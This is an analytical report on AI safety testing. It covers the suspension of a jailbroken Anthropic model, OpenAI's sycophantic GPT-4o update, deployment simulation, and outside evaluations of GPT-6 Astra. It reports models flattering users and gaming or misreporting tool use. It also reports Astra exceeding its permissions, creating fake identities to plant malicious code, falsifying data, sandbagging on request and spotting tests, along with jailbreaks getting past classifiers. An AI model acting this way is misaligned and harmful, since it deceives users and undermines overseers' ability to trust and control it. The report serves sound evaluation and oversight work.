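The government's reasoning is known mainly from unnamed officials and people close to them. One official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen national security defences. On this view, Fable was Mythos behind a filter, and people outside Anthropic had got past the filter within three days.

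Anthropic's documents partly support the worry. The company expected the safeguards to last days rather than months against the best attackers, and AISI was still working on its attack at launch. The officials who took Amazon's call could not know how much further Amazon's method would extend. They asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

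Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the flaws it had seen demonstrated as simple and already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Its fuller results, published on 30 June, added that Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

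The company also objected to how the government had acted. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

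Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask every day, and the model had helped them as it should.

The evidence on what Amazon got out of Fable favours Anthropic, even though Anthropic ran the comparison itself. The comparison shows that weaker models could match the outputs in the report, but not what someone more skilled might have got from Fable with the same method, so it does not fully answer the officials' worry. Anthropic says the method reached only into the safety margin, but it did not publish that conclusion until after two weeks of review with the government and Amazon.

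A voluntary pause of a day or two might have avoided an outage of nearly three weeks. It would also have set an awkward precedent, because testers find narrow jailbreaks in every model, and a company that paused for each one would rarely be able to offer its service. The order was poorly suited to the danger because it blocked foreign engineers who defend against American criminals while still letting those criminals use the model.

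Relations between the two sides were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). No published account shows that this dispute caused the June order, but it can't have made a quiet agreement on 12 June any easier.

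### What Anthropic changed before the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. By the arithmetic above, a classifier that fails 1% of the time would not stop a persistent attacker for long. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attack. It also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong.

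The fix, a new classifier, interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Some users decided that Fable had become less intelligent, though the model itself had not changed. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) recalls that an outside benchmarking firm traced the apparent decline to the classifier, which was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic opened a channel for researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks and said it would set up a team to monitor these reports around the clock. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards.

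### A scale for jailbreaks

Security teams have long scored software flaws by severity to decide how urgently to fix each one, but there was no equivalent scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

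Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used in a vast number of programs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose that a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could. Reviewers would score the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Here it would be large, because nobody else could find the flaw.
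- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. If it could uncover Log4Shell and nothing else, it would score zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A published one gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

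The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Finding a flaw like Log4Shell, discovered in 2021, would be a good reason to raise it, since one severe flaw in widely used software can do great damage even if the jailbreak used to find it is narrow.

If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the output is the same, but every security scanner already detects the flaw. The capability gain is therefore zero, and under the draft rules scoring stops there, with a rating of CJS-0.

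If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon finding would also score zero, or close to it. That makes the scale convenient for Anthropic, whose whole defence in June was that other models could do the same. The scale is still sensible, because blocking one product achieves little if the attacker can switch to another. But the baseline rises with every release. A jailbreak that counts as serious today could count as trivial in a year because several companies are selling the same capability, even though attackers would by then be better equipped.

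The scale alone would not have settled the dispute on 12 June, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain. Anthropic said that day that it had already compared Fable with other models, but officials would still have had to accept the company's comparison or run their own. With the scale, both sides would at least have known which comparison mattered.

### Criticism of the system card

While the models were offline, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the system card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, they complain that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depend on private test methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Outsiders cannot reproduce the results of the bounty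 or the automated attacker either, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of them.

The researchers criticize the card more sharply for giving declines in safety little prominence under a reassuring headline. They cite AISI's finding, which the card includes, that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. They also cite weaker resistance to prompt injection and worse handling of conversations about self-harm.

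The charge is only partly supported. Anthropic does mention the decline on self-harm in the card's opening summary. On prompt injection, the card reports the best result so far on one outside benchmark, and scores between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer use. Whether the model is "weaker" there depends on the test and on which older model it is compared with.

The self-harm results matter most to deployers. In long conversations about self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time in Anthropic's own app, where standing instructions tell it how to behave. For developers who connect to the model without such instructions, the figure was 58%, plus or minus 14 points. Anthropic tells developers to write similar instructions, but this advice is in the child-safety section of a card more than 300 pages long, so a company building a companion chatbot could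 easily miss it.

Simula also criticised a safeguard that made the model worse at some advanced tasks without telling the user. This appears to be the one Anthropic built to keep competitors from using Fable to develop frontier models. The card's list of changes shows that Anthropic replaced it on 11 June, two days after launch, with one that, like the other safeguards, switches to an Opus model. Simula found many of the same weaknesses in the other companies' cards and rated Anthropic's card better for its comparisons with competitors' models.

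### The same safeguards on later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reports that the classifiers now let all users look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. They still block users from doing this with compiled programs. Finding flaws in source code is close to what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, which helped trigger a national-security order less than three months before the Fable 5.1 release.

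Fable 5.1 also interrupts much less defensive work than Fable 5 did at launch, though more than Anthropic's Opus 5. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 still scores 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the classifiers interrupt tasks unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic rates the new safeguards as about as robust as the old ones. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking them, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and counted one as permitted work. Six produced no working exploit. The other four produced one, but in each case a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models to do as well alone. If that is wrong, these cases expose a gap, because a classifier that monitors Fable cannot detect what an attacker does with a different model.

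The company now also describes its results differently. In June it reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In September it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, giving as an example one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model. The headline claim in the September card is weaker than the one in the June card, since a universal jailbreak that only a few experts knew about might not qualify as critical. However, Trajectory Labs did not find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5.1 either.

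Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) shows how quickly the baseline for hacking ability can change. Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the card, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users three weeks earlier. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's and, for now, a wider safety margin.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These too are one model under two names, with strong hacking and biology safeguards on Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes that Anthropic has recently expanded. The bank's penetration tester would then get access based on a check of who they are, instead of depending on how a classifier labels their requests.

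## The GPT-4o update that passed its release checks

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and agree with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. This failure involved no attacker, unlike those the testers of Claude Fable 5 were trying to prevent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. The update had good evaluation scores, and the users who tried it early liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout.

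### What changed in training

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model by training it further, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

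For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but people also reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights can do this even if every signal works as intended. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a frank answer about someone's business idea gets 0.9 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a gushing answer gets 0.6 and 0.95. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.67. If the two signals count equally, the gushing answer scores higher, at about 0.78 to 0.70.

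The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks the combination made the model more sycophantic.

### What each check could detect

An offline evaluation scores a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts, with no users involved. It covers only the prompts and qualities that someone chose in advance.

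In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to a random group of users while everyone else keeps the old one, and then compares the groups. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the model. The company learns about the users' conversations mostly from a few totals, such as thumbs-up clicks and how often people return.

In informal expert testing, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Testers can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, but they see only a small number of conversations and their judgments are opinions.

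| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidates |
| A/B test | Whether users liked the new version and came back | Good |
| Expert testing | Whether the model behaved well in conversation | Slightly "off" |

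OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new features, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. Red-teamers looking for malware or weapons advice would probably have missed the sycophancy anyway. Testers posing as users in distress, as Microsoft's testers did with a chatbot, would have had a better chance of finding it.

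### Why good scores outweighed the testers

For a New York Times investigation, reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) spoke to more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The reporters describe an A/B test of several candidates for the update. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

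The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers objected, which matters because a manager can overrule a vague concern more easily than a specific one. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the launch decision. Both accounts may be partly right, since a complaint about excessive praise is also a complaint about tone.

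OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account names the person who made the final decision.

The testers' impressions were the only evidence OpenAI had on the question they had raised, though at the time the choice must have looked like several sets of numbers against a few people's impressions. None of those numbers contradicted the testers. The offline evaluations did not measure sycophancy, and the A/B test counted thumbs-up clicks and return visits, which flattery can raise. OpenAI had also just trained the model on thumbs-up data, so a good A/B result partly confirmed that the training had worked.

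OpenAI could have delayed this launch long enough to measure the change in tone behind the complaint, though halting a launch every time an employee dislikes a model's new tone would be unreasonable. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own.

The developer Simon Willison took OpenAI's account as more evidence that the whole AI industry "runs on 'vibes'". In this case, OpenAI released the update despite its testers' intuition that something was off, and the testers were right.

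### The rollback

Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was quick but could only reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

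That version, GG, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic, though less so than HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases.

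### What OpenAI promised, and what later releases show

On 2 May OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and even if A/B test results were good. The company also promised a sycophancy evaluation, early testing by volunteers in some cases, and notes on known limitations even for small updates.

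The sycophancy evaluation appeared within months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers and found 69% less of it among free users and 75% less among paying users. Measuring sycophancy directly is better than counting clicks, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the new model may partly have learned to produce answers that score well rather than to be less sycophantic. The card's section on sycophancy does not specify a score that would have stopped the launch.

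OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer because users found it too formal. A post quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, described the change as subtle and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The developer who started the thread complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in answers.

There are signs that OpenAI acted on its other promises too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests on emotional reliance that the company added in October 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before the launch, although partners are not the same as ordinary volunteers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* is a separate safety document for an incremental change to ChatGPT. The clearest blocking condition is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes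 alignment evaluations that a model must pass before employees can use it widely. OpenAI introduced these because of the model's hacking ability and its capacity to act alone, so they are only loosely connected to the lesson of April 2025.

These documents show that OpenAI now runs tests it previously lacked, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when a test conflicts with a business goal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff the safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting out a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Whether users returned each day was one of the measures on which HH had done better.

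*SpecEval* (2025), a paper from outside OpenAI, proposes a more systematic check in which one model writes test prompts for every statement in a provider's published rules and another model answers them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so going through it line by line would have exposed the missing test. *SpecEval* also criticises OpenAI for disclosing little about its behaviour evaluations until much later. That is slightly harsh, because OpenAI described its review process within a week of the rollback, although outsiders cannot rerun the tests from that description.

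### The rule of three

Even a test for the right fault can miss it if the fault is rare. By the formula used earlier for jailbreak attempts, a team that runs *n* independent test conversations will see no failures with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the true failure rate. To find the highest rate that such a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

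(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, gives the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure.

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. For a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean up to 100,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering that upper limit to 100 failures a day would take 3 million clean tests.

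The rule also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Three thousand rewordings of 30 prompts may provide little more information than 30 tests, because answers to rewordings of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

Scoring a few dozen conversations for flattery would probably have caught the sycophancy in the April update, because it was common enough for users to notice in a day. More tests of the kind OpenAI already had would not have caught it.

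### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI has since developed a pre-release test called deployment simulation, which uses large numbers of real conversations. An early version was called production evaluations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The team takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. The team uses the share of bad replies as a forecast, which it can check after release by grading real conversations in the same way.

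The method avoids the problem that models can often recognise handwritten tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the model labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

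The researchers tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
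| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. It was forecast to become much rarer but instead tripled, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues compared replaying with OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly. In categories that both covered, 13 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replaying correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the existing test predicted 7. Three of the existing test's six misses were on extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not detect any change.

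A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, was no less accurate on average across the 20 categories. Replaying did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company most needs to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell before the launch which categories they will occur in.

The team also registered only its first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. It then improved its software and registered new ones afterwards, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. That protects against fitting the forecasts to the results, but a launch committee would have had only the first set.

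Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the real product. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also expect more recent conversations to help. Other limits are harder to remove. The method replays one reply at a time, so it cannot show how a user and a new model change each other's behaviour over the following weeks. It uses only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI also does not expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate that would produce 500 faults a day across 100 million daily replies.

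Finding an unknown fault takes more data than measuring a known one, because an audit may overlook a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would need ten examples to find a fault. They wanted to be 95% sure of getting ten examples of every new fault, allowing for up to ten faults, so even 700,000 conversations let them rule out only rates above about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three, which assumes that one example is enough, would have given a bound of about 1 in 233,000.

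Replaying probably could have stopped the GPT-4o update if someone had told the grader to look for flattery, because the fault was common and showed up in single replies. But sycophancy is not among the 20 behaviours in the study, and the forecast for emotional reliance, perhaps the closest of them, was too low by a factor of three. The study also covered only "Thinking" models, which, unlike GPT-4o, reason before they answer.

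OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad answers on mental health would fall by about as much. The company judged the increase acceptable and released the model. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its software since making them. One of the method's main attractions is that its forecasts can be checked, and OpenAI says it will make checking them a priority.

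Agents are harder to replay because they change files and contact other systems. OpenAI has another model simulate those systems' responses so that an unreleased agent cannot damage anything real. When the simulating model had access to the original code and records of past tool calls, a model asked to pick out the real run did little better than chance.

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

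## GPT-6 Astra, outside testers and the rules on testing before release

Outside researchers can test an unreleased model only if the company gives them access, though they can replay old public conversations at any time. OpenAI gave several groups access to GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, had three days to test it. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested its safeguards.

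No American law required OpenAI to give Apollo any time for testing. Most outside testing depends on agreements between companies and testers, and during 2026 the White House became more interested in who should see new models first.

### OpenAI's own tests

Much of OpenAI's testing checked whether Astra would stay within limits. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that they had no permission to attack. With its safeguards off, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked that service in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In another test, models met a barrier such as an access-denied message. Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

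OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using the simulation method described earlier. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a service's secret key and used it without authorisation to read Slack messages.

These are clear improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests. Six days after the release, the company added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. By then AISI, the British government's testing body, had found a setting where the model was unreliable.

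### What the outside testers found

| Tester | Subject | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Conduct in simulated hacking exercises; ease of monitoring | The model's raw written reasoning; limited time | Attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, two of them with the reasoning visible | Falsified data in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for Sol |
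| SecureBio | Biology | Versions with and without safeguards | Its highest scores so far on virology troubleshooting |
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Isolated test environments | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for Sol |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection | A version with safeguards on | 8.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 tries, against 27.0% for Sol |
| Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks | A testing interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

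AISI's test was based on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so nothing it did could hurt anyone. Astra sometimes tried to slip malicious code into a software project unrelated to the exercise. To get the code accepted, it created fake identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust.

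This happened in 12% of runs when the rules did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they prohibited internet use more explicitly. Astra usually considered whether an action was allowed and often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. It noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking forbidden actions, so a model's belief that it is in a test is poor protection. In separate tests, AISI found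 no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

OpenAI's zero and AISI's 12% can both be right, because OpenAI planted two forbidden services close to the exercise, while AISI left what looked like a way out to the whole internet. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have thought better of Astra than the full evidence justified. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary most people are likely to read, describes Astra as better at "staying within its authorized scope" and leaves out AISI's result.

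Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but concluded that its results were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Apollo had very little time, and in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

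### Where insiders found more than outsiders

OpenAI's own security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, giving it up to 64 helper agents and no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. Irregular also saw Astra exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but never against a fully hardened target. Someone with only Irregular's results could reasonably have doubted that Astra belonged in the Critical category. But the two groups probably tested different targets, so the difference in results may not be due only to time and computing power.

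The same happened with jailbreaks. The four private firms found none that met the criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden work and leave the model capable enough to do it. OpenAI's internal search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company then added mitigations. Its own attackers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of the automated search used about 200,000 GPU hours, not counting the attacking models. OpenAI may have dealt with those jailbreaks before the firms began. Even so, it acknowledges that its privileged access made jailbreaks easier to find, which makes the firms' failure to find any that qualified less reassuring.

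Astra did worse on prompt injection in Gray Swan's outside test than in OpenAI's own. In OpenAI's automated test, it resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's figure for 15 attempts was 8.5%. The two tests count attempts differently, so the comparison is rough, but repetition alone probably does not explain the gap. Gray Swan had picked its 1,810 attacks from public competitions, while OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker of its own making. A model may well resist the kind of attacker it was trained against better than an unfamiliar one.

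### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it tracks every finding from the private firms and whether each one is fixed. It does not publish a count, so outsiders cannot work out how much the firms contributed.

The clearest change came with "dots", the always-on, Astra-powered agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September. Internal and external testers posed as colleagues, shops and other software, and tried to get the agents to leak information. They found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and how they asked for permission. OpenAI rewrote its policy on when an agent should ask its user, then retested selected cases, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask.

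OpenAI attributes no change in Astra to AISI's findings. One of the problems AISI found looks fixable, but the card does not report a fix. The ordinary customer interface often failed to supply a summary of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% of summaries missing on long simulated hacking runs. Anyone who relies on those summaries to supervise an agent would have large gaps in the record.

### What customers need to know

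Astra came with a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a task that seems to go beyond what the user wanted. A deployer's protection depends on how it connects to the model, which it may have decided for other reasons. OpenAI does not run the monitor on its older Chat Completions interface. On the newer Responses interface, the monitor can flag requests that lack a lasting conversation identifier, but it cannot join them into one history or pause the conversation automatically. A deployer whose agent sends requests without this identifier therefore needs its own log of each session.

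Business customers can set up automatic alerts for when the monitor flags possible misbehaviour. Customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI to keep their data may not get a detailed explanation of why a task stopped. That is a reasonable trade-off for privacy, but their engineers should know about it in advance.

The policy on asking permission also reduced how often the models caused bad outcomes in deliberately tricky office tasks, from 18.8% to 8.0% of the time for Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised purchases or payments in 4.3% of the relevant tests, so a shop or a finance department would be unwise to rely on the policy alone.

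Long-running agents can also overstep their limits more often as tasks accumulate. OpenAI gave a dot a series of tasks in which the limits kept changing without the user spelling them out. The agent overstepped in 8.6% of cases when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of these cases was severe. A deployer could reduce the risk by starting a new session for each job or restating the limits.

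OpenAI also sent 16,600 attack emails to dots, spread over 100 simulated inboxes, and none succeeded. The emails were not independent, because the agent in each inbox received 166 of them. If each inbox counts as one trial, the rule of three only rules out a failure rate above about 3% per inbox. If the emails had been independent, the limit would have been about 1 in 5,500 per email.

### What outside evaluators need

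*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. It proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, and they have little information about the model. At the highest, they can examine the model's internal workings and have comprehensive information about it. More access reduces false negatives, which are tests that miss a real danger. The tests of Astra are a practical example.

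Published testing periods vary widely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with several months in the past. The non-profit METR, which measures what AI agents can do, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 that spring and about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. Apollo had three days with Astra, which is short even by recent standards. AISI also ran out of time to complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra when it acted as an agent, which was probably the most important thing to know about the model.

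If Astra falsifies data in 0.17% of runs, a tester whose query limit allows only 100 runs has an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo had a high limit and could run the task 10,000 times. With a lower limit, it might have reported that Astra never falsifies data.

**Versions without safeguards.** Refusals can make a model look incapable. On one of OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% mark set by experts. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. Astra's true ability lies somewhere between the two scores, and to find out where, a tester needs a version that does not refuse. SecureBio received such a version, so it could measure Astra's knowledge separately from its refusals. It also tested the safeguards on their own. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%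 for Sol, but it allowed slightly fewer harmless requests.

Apollo could not see Sol's reasoning, so it compared how often Astra suspected it was being tested with figures for the older GPT-5.5. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, though it warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform on request, which makes any test of its abilities less reliable.

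Outside results on Astra appeared in a document that OpenAI edits and publishes. OpenAI included AISI's unflattering findings, which counts in its favour, but readers cannot know whether it left anything out. When METR published its report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the report.

### Why companies limit access

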